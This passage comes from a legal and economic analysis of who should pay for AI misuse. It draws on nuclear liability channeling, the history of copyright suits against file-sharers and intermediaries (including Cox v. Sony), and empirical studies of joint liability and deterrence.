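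Nuclear law goes further in replacing one defendant with another. The EU directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions, chiefly the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Under these, victims can generally claim only against the operator of the plant, even if a supplier delivered a faulty part or a contractor made the mistake. Under this rule, which lawyers call channeling, victims know whom to sue and one insured company covers the loss. The operator can recover the money only from someone who intended the damage or agreed by contract to bear the cost. A saboteur would therefore usually owe the victims nothing directly, but the operator could sue him and the state could imprison him. A careless contractor would normally pay nothing unless his contract said otherwise.

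If lawmakers channeled AI liability in the same way, the effect would depend on whom they chose as the operator. The nuclear conventions hold the company that runs a reactor liable and protect any other company that built it. A close copy for AI would make the brokerage liable to its investors and protect the developer. If lawmakers channeled liability to the developer instead, the careless brokerage would owe its investors nothing, and the grandfather would have to sue the service, which could then try to recover the money from the fraudster.

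AI companies also take on some of their customers' costs by contract. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over AI output and to pay the resulting damages. The copyright owner can still sue the customer, who owes as much as before, but the AI company pays. This helps honest customers, who can infringe copyright without meaning to, but it may also make them less careful about checking the output.

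The promises came with conditions that left some of the risk with the customer. Google excluded customers who infringed on purpose, Microsoft required customers to use its built-in filters, and OpenAI excluded customers who knew or should have known that the output was infringing. In California, the Civil Code voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that he knows is unlawful when he does it, so the fraudster could not pass his debt to the cloning service this way even if the service agreed.

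## Whether users are still pursued: the record of copyright enforcement

A fraudster who legally owes the grandfather $1,000,000 has little to fear if nobody sues or prosecutes him. Solowey predicts that wrongdoers will be neglected in this way once a richer company is also liable. Copyright offers the longest record for testing his prediction, because for more than forty years rights holders have chosen between suing the people who copy their work and suing the companies that make copying easy.

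Copyright owners have usually preferred to sue companies, but they have also sued individual users. The recording industry sued tens of thousands of individuals in the same years that it sued file-sharing services. One film company filed a record number of suits against individuals in 2025, when internet providers could still be liable for their customers' piracy.

### The user's wrong is part of the case against the toolmaker

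A person who copies a work without permission is a direct infringer. A company that contributes to someone else's copying may be a contributory infringer, and a company that profits directly from copying that it had the power to stop may be vicariously liable. Both are forms of secondary liability under the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A company can't be secondarily liable if no user infringed.

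To hold a toolmaker liable for its users' copying, a rights holder has to prove that users broke the law, so a user's good defense also protects the toolmaker. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, whose Betamax recorder let people tape television programs. Some owners could have used it to copy and sell films, but taping a program to watch it later was lawful. Because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, Sony wasn't liable for selling it.

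The film studios in that case asked for nothing from any Betamax owner. Copyright law requires proof that somebody infringed, but it doesn't require the rights holder to sue the infringer or even know his name. The infringer is still liable, generally jointly with the contributory infringer, and the rights holder decides whether to collect from him.

### Why rights holders sued the companies

Before the internet, copyright owners sued counterfeiters and ignored people who taped albums for friends. Lemley and Reese (2004), in *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation*, explain that this made economic sense because counterfeiters were few and each did enough harm to be worth a lawsuit, while a home taper cost the owner one sale at most. File-sharing removed this difference, because a teenager could now give a song to thousands of strangers for almost nothing.

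Napster, which appeared in June 1999, let people find music on one another's computers through a central index. It had 70 million users at its peak. Lemley and Reese report that taking even a low-stakes copyright case to final judgment could cost $250,000. At that price, taking 1% of Napster's users to trial would have cost $175 billion, about seven times the world's annual sales of recorded music. The record companies sued Napster instead, and it shut down in 2001.

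The next generation of programs had no central index, and in 2003 a trial court refused to hold two of their distributors, Grokster and StreamCast, liable for what users did. According to Lemley and Reese, that defeat prompted the recording industry to start suing users, reluctantly. The industry also appealed, hoping that a win against the distributors would make suits against users unnecessary. This sequence fits Solowey's prediction well, because the industry turned to users only when it could no longer shut down the toolmaker.

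Later events fit less well with the idea that holding developers liable draws enforcement away from users. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster and StreamCast, finding that a jury could hold them liable because they had promoted their software as a tool for infringement. The suits against users continued. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposed the campaign, counted 5,460 suits in 2004 and, in EFF (2008), about 8,650 in 2005. The ABA Journal's *Breaking Up Downloading* found the industry still filing 700 to 750 a month more than two years into the campaign.

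The industry had probably learned that beating a toolmaker didn't end the copying. EFF describes users moving from Napster to Aimster and AudioGalaxy, then to LimeWire, Morpheus and Kazaa, and then in part to eDonkey and BitTorrent. When some companies agreed to filter out infringing files, unfiltered programs soon overtook theirs. BitTorrent was largely the work of one unemployed programmer, and by 2008 open-source file-sharing networks no longer depended on any particular company. A win against a toolmaker protects users from lawsuits only if it also solves the rights holder's problem.

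### The campaign against 35,000 people

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, filed its first 261 suits against ordinary file-sharers on September 8, 2003. Its investigators used the same software as the file-sharers to find people offering songs, and noted their internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Only the user's internet provider could match an address to a customer.

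The industry at first demanded names from providers without first filing a lawsuit, under a special subpoena power in a 1998 copyright law. Verizon fought these demands, and in December 2003 a federal appeals court agreed that the power didn't cover files on customers' own computers. From January 2004 the industry had to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a judge to order the provider to identify him. So even a plaintiff who wants to pursue the user may depend on a company in the middle to identify that user.

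The music industry sued about 35,000 people in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Music industry stops suing song swappers*. Nearly all settled, for about $3,500 on average, because a lawyer would have cost more. Many defendants were easy to sympathize with. A twelve-year-old in public housing in New York paid $2,000 and had to apologize publicly. The industry dropped its case against a grandmother whose computer couldn't run the program she had supposedly used. A jury ordered Jammie Thomas, a single mother, to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, but the judge threw out the verdict because of a faulty jury instruction.

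The average risk was small, despite those alarming stories. Suppose 20 million Americans shared music during those years. The chance of being among the 35,000 was then about one in 570, and at $3,500 each, the expected cost was about $6 a person over five years. A song cost 99 cents on iTunes, so a rational file-sharer who wanted more than six songs would have taken the risk. The industry did increase the deterrent effect by publicizing the suits, since frightened listeners may greatly overestimate their chance of being next.

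In December 2008 the industry announced that it had stopped filing new suits against individuals, though it kept existing cases going. Ray Beckerman, a lawyer who defended file-sharers, called the announcement a lie and told Intellectual Property Watch that hundreds of new suits had just begun (*RIAA to Scale Down US Copyright Litigation*, 2008). The campaign was at least winding down, and money was one reason. If nearly everyone paid the average amount, the industry took in about $120 million, less than its legal costs.

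The other reason was that several internet providers had agreed to pass warnings to customers and cut off those who ignored them. Mitch Bainwol, the RIAA's chairman, said the industry was replacing "one form of deterrent with another form of deterrent". In a few months it had sent more notices than in five years of lawsuits. Intermediaries had taken over from the courts, as Solowey would expect, but users still received the warnings and could still lose their connections.

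### What the threats did to file-sharing

The lawsuits frightened people for a while. Internet News' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reported Nielsen figures showing that Morpheus and iMesh each lost about 15% of their visitors in the week after the recording industry announced in 2003 that it would sue file-sharers. Using national survey data, *Lesson Spurned* found that file-sharing fell sharply that year and then rose again.

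Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked how many files 2,056 Kazaa users offered as the threats and lawsuits unfolded in 2003 and 2004. The users were chosen from the network's 6,000 most active. They cut back at first, and those who shared a great many files reacted much more than those who shared a few, which makes sense because the industry aimed mostly at heavy sharers. But plenty of music remained available, since one remaining copy is enough to supply everyone else. The study covered only Kazaa, so it provides little evidence about people who switched to another network.

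Sweden provides a cleaner test. A law that took effect on April 1, 2009 let copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers name the customer behind an IP address. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which made no such change, and used total internet traffic to estimate piracy. The law cut traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in the first six months, but these effects then almost completely disappeared.

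The economists Adermon and Liang blame weak enforcement. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), an earlier version of their study, reports that Swedish traffic fell 40% overnight. But a year and a half later, no court case had forced a provider to hand over a name, because providers had appealed every order. Three of them had also promised to destroy the records that connected addresses to customers. Swedes apparently noticed that nobody was being punished. In a passage quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014), Adermon and Liang conclude that convictions seem necessary for such a law to work for long.

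Sweden's new law coincided with the prosecution of a toolmaker. The operators of The Pirate Bay, then the largest BitTorrent site, went on trial in February 2009, and a court convicted four of them on April 17. Adermon and Liang think the publicity around the trial made the new law more frightening. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from that prosecution, and the two threats may have deterred more people together than either would have alone.

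Under France's 2009 law, known as Hadopi after the agency that enforced it, file-sharers received a warning for each of the first two detected offenses and could face a judge after the third. Two groups of economists reached different conclusions about the law.

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with sales in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales moved in step with the others until March 2009, when parliament began publicly debating the anti-piracy law, and were 22% to 25% higher than the comparison predicted from then on. Sales rose 30% in genres with heavy piracy, such as rap, but only 7% in genres with little, such as classical and jazz, which makes coincidence less likely. The major record labels supplied the data, and the industry's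 international federation paid Danaher to present the results.

The French law took effect in October 2009, and the first warnings went out in September 2010. Nobody had received a penalty when the data ended, so the French weren't reacting to punishment. Danaher and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the threat from that of the public education that came with it.

Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, had a polling firm survey 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. Those who thought detection likely were somewhat less likely to use file-sharing networks. But file sharing could itself affect how people judged the risk, since those who share files without trouble learn that detection is rare. To correct for this, the researchers used a common mistaken belief about the law, that the agency also monitored people who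 swapped hard drives. This belief raised people's estimates of the risk but should not otherwise have affected what they downloaded. After the correction, a higher perceived risk had no significant effect on whether people shared files or how often, although the corrected estimates were less precise.

They attribute this to the lack of a penalty for a first detection. A person who planned to stop after his first warning could share files until it came without being fined, so the size of the eventual fine gave him no reason not to start. By the end of 2013 the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, 250,000 second warnings and fewer than 1,000 third warnings, and 54 cases had led to legal action, about one for every 44,000 first warnings. People with many file-sharing friends were also more likely to use sources that the agency didn't monitor.

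Both studies can be right if the arguments over the law steered some people to iTunes and the threat had little effect on committed file-sharers. In all three countries, people responded quickly when they expected punishment, and in Sweden the response vanished once they saw there was none. A law that leaves users fully liable is therefore a weak deterrent when almost nobody enforces it. Making toolmakers liable may draw lawsuits away from users, but this does little to weaken deterrence if nobody was suing users anyway.

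### Cox v. Sony and the new test for toolmakers

After the campaign ended, the major record companies returned to suing intermediaries. Their main target was Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. A monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe. Cox warned customers, suspended some, and could terminate a customer's service after 13 notices.

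The record companies, led by Sony, said Cox was protecting its revenue. It had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement the notices identified. A jury found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion.

The size of the verdict explains why the industry sued Cox rather than individual users. At the old average of $3,500, it would have needed about 286,000 settlements with individuals to collect the same amount, eight times the number of people it had sued. An appeals court later threw out the award and ordered a new calculation, but agreed that Cox was a contributory infringer because the company had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

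On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, said a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement, as Grokster did through its marketing, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Thomas noted that owners can still sue individuals, but conceded that doing so "does little to stem the tide".

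Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the new test. She would have let copyright owners argue that a provider aided and abetted infringement, as victims of other wrongs can. A company could then be liable if it knew that a particular customer would almost certainly infringe and helped him anyway. In her view, Cox was not liable because a notice identifies the internet connection of a household or dormitory, not the person using it.

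Congress had protected providers from copyright liability if they adopted and reasonably carried out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. With no liability to fear, she objected, Cox could now drop its warnings. Even a customer who told Cox that another provider had disconnected them for piracy could still get a connection. The warnings and suspensions penalized users, and they existed partly because providers could be held liable.

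In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the Cox decision to also protect AI companies when their customers use a tool to infringe but the companies themselves do not. Justice Sotomayor's approach would protect a hosted AI service less than it protected Cox, because the service receives each request from a particular account and can read what the customer asked for.

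### Suits against users since Cox

If liable companies draw lawsuits away from users, suits against users should increase now that internet providers are much safer from liability. The providers have benefited. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* reported that the labels dropped two of their largest remaining cases less than a month after the ruling. A third provider, RCN, has asked a New Jersey court to end what it calls the last such case by the major labels, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

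There is little sign so far that the labels have resumed suing listeners. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) expected copyright owners to try untested legal theories and to lobby Congress. Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* describes two bills in Congress that would help copyright owners get court orders blocking foreign pirate sites. One of them would also give internet providers broad protection from liability, which would keep providers involved in enforcement without making them pay for their customers' infringement.

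Suits against individual users are at record levels, but the growth began before Cox. Most come from Strike 3 Holdings, which produces pornographic films and tracks people who share them over BitTorrent. It filed 3,465 suits in 2023, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Strike 3’ Files Record Number of Piracy Lawsuits in 2023* (2023). It filed 3,932 in 2024 and 4,088 in 2025, nearly all against unnamed individuals, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3’s Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025* (2025). The company accounts for more than half of all recent copyright suits in the United States.

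The law firm blog post *Strike 3 Holdings Files Over 100 New Copyright Infringement Lawsuits* (Russell Firm, 2026) reports more than 100 new cases from April 17 to 24, 2026. The 2025 average was about 79 a week. One week of filings can't show that Cox changed anything, especially since Strike 3 files its cases in batches.

The earlier growth is more informative. Strike 3's filings against users rose every year after 2020, even though lower courts were holding Cox liable for its customers' infringement, which gave at least the music companies a rich defendant to sue. Strike 3 made suing users profitable by filing nearly identical complaints, getting the customer's name from the internet provider, and usually settling for several thousand dollars. It also helps that the law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work willfully infringed, and probably that defendants are embarrassed.

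The record companies and Strike 3 therefore behaved differently under the same law. The record companies turned their attention to internet providers, which could also be held liable, because their suits against individuals had lost money, as Solowey would predict. Strike 3 was making money from individuals and kept suing them. What a victim of AI misuse will do depends on which of these plaintiffs he resembles. The grandfather has a large claim, which should interest a lawyer. But he has no IP address to start from and no fixed damages to threaten the fraudster with, and the fraudster may have no money left.

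Cheaper procedures make it easier to pursue individuals. Lemley and Reese proposed a quick administrative process for clear cases, such as people who upload more than 50 files in a month. Lithuania now has a similar process, and since 2023 its media regulator has been able to fine file-sharers without going to court. *Lithuanian Watchdog Fines Torrent Tracker Users for Pirating Local Blockbuster* (Van der Sar, 2025) reports that the regulator fined more than 30 people for sharing one local film. The fine for a first offense is usually €140. The regulator also blocked more than 250 internet domains in 2025, so it both pursues users and obstructs the services.

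### Who gets sued over what an AI produces

AI changes the legal relationship between user and toolmaker because the company's own system makes the copy. A rights holder can therefore accuse the company of direct infringement, which doesn't require anyone else to have broken the law, so the case no longer has to involve the customer who typed the request.

Disney and Universal took this approach in June 2025, when they sued the image generator Midjourney but none of its customers. They accused the company of copying characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions, both in training its model and in producing pictures on request. Their main claim was direct infringement, and they added a secondary claim in case the court decided that the customers were the ones making the copies. Midjourney's revenue was $300 million in 2024, according to the studios' complaint, while a typical customer had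 paid a subscription fee and made some pictures. An order against the company could also stop all of its customers at once, an advantage that record companies had seen in suing Napster.

Cox weakens the studios' secondary claim. Because Midjourney plainly has lawful uses, the studios would have to show that it encouraged copying, not just that it knew about infringement. As evidence, they can point to pictures of their characters that Midjourney displayed on its own site. If both this claim and the direct claim failed, the studios could sue only Midjourney's customers, and they would face the same costs of suing individuals that defeated the recording industry.

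GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because their prompts produced them. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected that argument. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run them, and that simple prompts from users had been enough to bring out the lyrics.

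GEMA sued no users. It licenses music, and its dispute was with a company that could buy a license, so it had little reason to pursue someone who wanted the lyrics to a birthday song. The ruling leaves room for a different result when the user is mainly responsible for the output, for example by giving a model half a song and repeatedly prompting it for the rest. xAI says Terry Harwood kept rewording his requests to Grok until a safeguard failed, which would put him closer to that case.

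Two Chinese courts have heard cases about Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. In February 2024 one of them, the Guangzhou Internet Court, held the operator of an AI drawing website directly liable for producing pictures of him on request. The court faulted the operator for providing no way to complain and for failing to warn users that they might infringe other people's rights. It awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, to the rights holder, which did not sue any users.

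The second case resembled contributory infringement. A platform in Hangzhou let users train and share small add-on models, and some users chose pictures of Ultraman, trained a model on them and published it. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform hadn't infringed directly but should have known what its users were doing and done more to stop it. An appeals court agreed in December 2024, and the platform had to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,100. The platform's liability depended on the users' wrongdoing, but the rights holder sued only the platform. With so little money at stake, suing the uploaders as well would probably have cost more than it recovered, and removing the model from the platform gave the rights holder most of what it wanted.

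The adult film producer Strike 3 has continued to sue individual users while it has a much richer defendant, Meta, in court. It sued Meta in July 2025, alleging that the company had downloaded thousands of pornographic films over BitTorrent to train AI models. Meta answered that the downloads looked like "personal use" by employees, contractors or visitors on its network. Van der Sar reports in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific ‘John Doe’ Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive* that Strike 3 then identified the anonymous defendant in one of its ordinary file-sharing suits as an executive at Meta's virtual-reality division. Strike 3 says he downloaded nearly 20,000 files at home for work, and it wants to connect his case to the one against Meta, which could be worth $446 million. Meta denies any link.

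## Whether people take less care when others share the bill

Copyright suits show how often victims sue users, but users who share the damages with developers could take less care even if every one of them were sued. Researchers have tested this mostly outside AI, through laboratory experiments on students and death statistics from American states that changed their rules on who pays damages.

### Four wrongdoers and one victim

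Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021), in *Incentivized Torts*, studied what happens when several people can each choose to harm the same victim. They divided 200 students at Appalachian State University into groups of five, with four possible wrongdoers and one victim. Everyone started each round with 24 tokens worth cash. A possible wrongdoer could keep his 24 tokens or trade them for 35. If at least one of the four traded, the victim lost all her tokens.

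In some sessions the wrongdoers owed the victim nothing. In the others, those who traded split a 24-token repayment to her equally. Under this rule, a student who traded alone ended up with 11 tokens, while four who traded together ended up with 29 each. Trading was profitable only if at least three people did it. In each round, every potential wrongdoer stated whether he would trade if none, one, two or all three of the others did.

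| People who trade | Each one's share of the damages | Each one's tokens afterwards | Willing to trade, with liability | Willing to trade, without liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 11 | 15% | 49% |
| 2 | 12 | 23 | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 92% | 88% |
| 4 | 6 | 29 | 96% | 89% |

With liability, willingness to trade rises most at the group size where the harmful trade becomes profitable. In a pilot with 64 students, trading was profitable for two people, and willingness rose from 13% for a student acting alone to 95% for a student with one companion. This makes it more likely that people were responding to the payoffs and not just copying others.

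This is the most direct evidence that dilution can change behavior, and the only study here in which people paid real money for harm they chose to do. The row that best matches an AI user and a developer is the second, in which two parties split the bill evenly. There the harm still didn't pay, though only by one token, and 30% of students were willing to do it, twice as many as would act alone. In general a wrongdoer with these payoffs gains from the harm if his share of the damages, s, satisfies

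35 − 24s > 24

which means that s has to be below about 46%. A misuser with money might therefore go ahead if a court put most of the fault on the developer. Most American states wouldn't let a deliberate wrongdoer reduce what he owes the victim in this way, but he could end up in the same position if the developer paid first and then recovered only his share from him. Under the residual liability that Hay and Spier favor, he would pay first and be left with 11 tokens however many companies were also liable.

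The experiment differs from AI misuse in several ways. Each student's bill shrank because other students chose to do the same harm for the same reward. A voice-cloning service doesn't join its customer in defrauding the grandfather, and it can spend money to prevent the fraud, which nobody in the experiment could do. The students were also certain to be caught and always able to pay. If a fraudster already expects to pay nothing, sharing the bill can't reduce what he expects to pay.

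The harm was also unusually easy to justify. Once one person had traded, the victim had already lost everything, so a second trader did her no further harm. That may be why willingness to trade rose from 49% to 80% even in the sessions without liability, where having a companion did not change anyone's payoff. And when three people traded, their combined holdings rose from 72 tokens to 105, a gain larger than the victim's loss of 24. Pollution from a useful factory can also come with gains that exceed the harm, but fraud only moves money from the victim to the thief.

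Dillbary and colleagues have only thin evidence for their stronger conclusion that group liability can encourage harm. The difference between 96% and 89% in the last row is small enough to be chance. When students had to decide whether to trade without knowing what the others would do, 68% traded with liability and 82% without it. If liability made no difference, a gap that large would turn up between 7% and 15% of the time, depending on the statistical test. With only 36 decision-makers in each version, the experiment may have been too small to confirm a modest deterrent effect. When the researchers told students a story about factories switching from limestone to cement, the figures were 85% and 92%, a gap that could easily be chance.

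After the last round, the students rated how fair the harm was on a scale from 0 to 5. On average, those who might have to pay thought trading was fair to the victim, presumably because she got her tokens back. Those who owed nothing thought it was unfair to her. In both versions, students rated trading as fairer to the group as a whole when more people did it. A careless AI user might likewise feel less guilty if he knew that a solvent company would fully compensate the victim. But these students were paying the compensation themselves, and they may have felt differently if someone else had paid. Dillbary and colleagues also warn against extending their results to bodily injury, where people may be more reluctant to do harm.

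### What happened when states limited joint liability

In the 1980s many American states began to limit joint and several liability. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell after these reforms. If sharing a bill made people careless, deaths should have risen.

They begin with a model in which two parties can each take care, but a court can't observe their care perfectly. As with the two firms sharing a landfill, each party has the right incentive if it pays for the harm it added. If the two are an AI developer and a brokerage that sends AI-written letters to investors, and both were careless, the right payment depends on how their mistakes combine.

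| Harm if only one is careless | Harm if both are careless | Right payment for each when both are careless | Payment under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $500,000, too little |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000, correct |
| $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $500,000, too much |

The first row covers precautions that can replace each other, such as a filter and a human check, either of which would usually catch a bad letter. A several-only rule makes both parties too lax in this case. The last row covers cases more like aircraft maintenance, where one careless mechanic can be enough to bring down the plane, and the same rule makes everyone too cautious.

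Carvell and colleagues assume that under joint liability the victim collects everything from the richer party and the other pays nothing. The developer would then owe $1,000,000 in every row, more than the harm its own carelessness added, so it takes too much care. The brokerage owes nothing, so it takes too little. This is Solowey's prediction in mathematical form, since the rich defendant has in effect replaced the other one. The model doesn't show whether accidents would rise or fall after a reform, because one party becomes more careful and the other less careful.

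The three economists used every US death certificate from 1981 to 2004. They compared accidental death rates before and after each state's reform with the rates in other states, adjusting for age, income, unemployment, alcohol consumption and each state's long-term trend. They excluded car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Deaths from the remaining accidents fell by 2.8% after a state limited joint liability. If every state had done so, about 1,400 fewer people would have died each year.

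Several checks suggest that the reforms caused the fall. It was larger, about 4.6%, for reforms more than five years old, which makes sense if people need time to learn about a new rule. Car crashes and overdoses didn't change significantly. Better medical treatment is an unlikely explanation, because deaths outside hospitals fell as well. The decline also didn't begin in the two years before the reforms.

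Carvell and colleagues think the reforms worked by giving rich defendants a reason to bring other people into court. Suppose a fraudster who used the cloning service has $50,000, and a jury would assign him 30% of the fault. Under joint liability, the service owes the grandfather the full $1,000,000 and can recover at most $50,000 from the fraudster. Under a several-only rule, proving his part in the fraud saves the service $300,000, at least six times as much, even if he has no money. In the version published in 2012, Carvell and colleagues emphasize that this can make even judgment-proof people more careful, because someone with no assets still wants to avoid a lawsuit, which takes time and may involve legal fees.

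That mechanism is plausible, but the death statistics don't show it, because they don't record who was sued. It also depends on the other person having to appear in the case. Some states let a defendant blame someone who is absent, as the Utah care company did with its former employee. A cloning service in such a state could blame an unidentified fraudster without looking for him.

The study is better evidence against one way of dividing damages than against making toolmakers liable. The reforms changed how much of other people's share the rich defendant had to pay, but it could be sued both before and after them. Developers who object to paying for their customers' fault can fairly cite the result, but it doesn't support a rule that developers should pay nothing.

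### Why the evidence on joint liability is mixed

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) studied the same kind of reform from 1981 to 2000 and found no benefit. Deaths outside car crashes were about 2% higher after a state limited joint liability, a difference too small to rule out chance. With car crashes included, deaths were nearly 3% higher, a statistically significant difference. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) found that limits on joint liability were associated with more road deaths.

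Carvell and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to drug overdoses, which Rubin and Shepherd counted as accidents. Overdose deaths were rising while other accidental deaths were falling, and tort law can have had little to do with them, so leaving them out seems right. Carvell and colleagues also allow for each state's own trend. When Rubin and Shepherd did this in one of their checks, their 2% rise became a fall of about 1.4%, which also could have been chance. The later study probably has the better method, but the direction of the effect depends on choices like these, so the effect isn't firmly established.

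Research on medical malpractice is also inconclusive. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka that found limits on joint liability reduced preventable complications. But *Does Tort Deter* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) cites an earlier review that found too little evidence on this reform to judge its effect on patients.

All of these studies concern accidents. About a quarter of the deaths that Carvell and colleagues counted were from falls, and others were from drownings, suffocations and fires. The improvement came among children under six and people over 64, with almost none among working-age adults, and the researchers suggest that people like landlords became more careful. A landlord who repairs a stair rail is reasonably comparable to a brokerage that checks its letters, but we can learn little from him about a man who clones a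 young woman's voice to rob her grandfather.

The right rule may also depend on whether the company can supervise the other party. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* explains that economists generally prefer joint liability where one party can supervise another, as a main contractor supervises subcontractors, and proportionate shares where the parties act independently. A company that hosts its AI model looks more like the main contractor, while the developer of a downloadable model has a stronger case for paying only its own share.

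### When somebody else has already paid

Another group of reforms comes closer to what critics of toolmaker liability fear. Under the traditional collateral source rule, an injurer had to pay full damages even if the victim's insurance had already covered part of the loss. Many states changed the rule so that the insurer's payments could reduce what the injurer owed.

Carvell and colleagues found that accidental deaths rose by about 4.5% after these reforms, enough to cancel the gain from limiting joint liability. The increase faded after four or five years and was concentrated among older people, who are the most likely to have Medicare or other insurance payments for a court to subtract. Rubin and Shepherd, who disagree with them about joint liability, also found nearly 5% more deaths where courts had to subtract the insurer's payments, and most of that increase remained after they controlled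 for state trends.

This is fairly good evidence that careless people respond when a third party's payment reduces what they owe. An AI company that compensates a victim could have the same effect if its payment came off the user's bill and nobody asked him to repay it. For the insurance case, Rubin and Shepherd suggest that the insurer pay the victim and then collect the money from the injurer, so that the victim is not paid twice and the injurer still owes the full amount. An AI company that paid the victim and then pursued the user for the money would achieve the same result. xAI is attempting this in its suit against Terry Harwood.

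Car insurance offers similar evidence on a larger scale. From the 1970s, some states adopted no-fault laws, which make a driver's own insurer pay for his injuries and limit his right to sue the other driver. Careless drivers are therefore less likely to be sued. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. It estimated that no-fault limits on liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%, and that wider insurance coverage raised them too. NBER's summary of the study, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the no-fault effect at about 10% and suggests that drivers may speed a little more, skip the seat belt or drive further.

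*On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, gives Cohen and Dehejia's finding some support. It found more traffic deaths where the law required drivers to buy more insurance. But an earlier analysis of no-fault laws by Paul Zador and Adrian Lund found the opposite. If Cohen and Dehejia are right, drivers take less care when they are less exposed to damages, even though they are also risking their own lives. An office worker who forwards an AI-written letter without checking it runs no physical risk, so his caution may depend more on the threat of damages.

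No-fault laws largely remove a driver's liability to the people he injures, rather than just sharing it. In AI law, they resemble Pearson's proposed shield and the AI LEAD Act's rule for dismissing careless customers from lawsuits. They are weaker evidence against rules that keep the user liable and make a company liable too. A car insurer also can't intervene while its customer is driving, whereas a hosted AI service can refuse a user's request.

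### Whether individuals respond to lawsuits at all

Dilution matters only if people pay attention to the threat of damages. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals*, asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they were to do various risky things, such as lending house guests a boat without life jackets. One group read that the law imposed no consequences, another that they could face a significant criminal fine, and a third that they might be sued and have to pay for injuries. The fourth group read nothing about the law.

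The threat of a fine made students much less willing to take the risks, while the threat of a lawsuit had no statistically significant effect. If people generally behave this way, sharing damages with an AI company weakens deterrence very little, because individuals were already giving the damages little thought. Most of the deterrence would come from the threat of prosecution, and a developer's civil liability doesn't reduce a criminal sentence.

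On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, the law professor John Goldberg reasonably objected that the students who read about lawsuits were also told that there were "no laws or rules against" the activities. The researchers presumably meant that the activities weren't crimes. But tort law does contain rules against carelessness, and a student could have read the sentence as permission to take the risk as long as he paid for any damage. Goldberg suspects that the wording might even encourage people to take the risk. The study also measured what students said they would do, and students answering about imaginary guests and an imaginary boat may not have vividly pictured a ruinous court judgment.

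An experiment by Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel, with money at stake, gave a different result. One participant chose how much to invest in a risky activity that could cost a passive participant money. At first, 86% chose the amount that brought them the most profit. That share fell to 65% when the researchers announced the socially desirable amount, to 58% when participants could also be publicly faulted for exceeding it, and to 33% when those who were caught also had to compensate the person they had hurt. Mark Geistfeld, who reviewed the experiment for Jotwell, thinks participants may not have noticed the moral question until the researchers announced a standard, because the first stage looked so much like a mathematics problem.

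Both experiments make more sense if a lawsuit deters people partly by marking what they did as wrong. The students who heard there was no rule ignored the prospect of paying, while the investors changed their behavior as soon as they heard a standard, before any money was at stake. If a law adds the developer as a defendant, a careless user is still in the wrong. A law that excused careless users would remove both the damages and the message that they should check the AI's output, so it might reduce care by more than the loss of damages alone would suggest.

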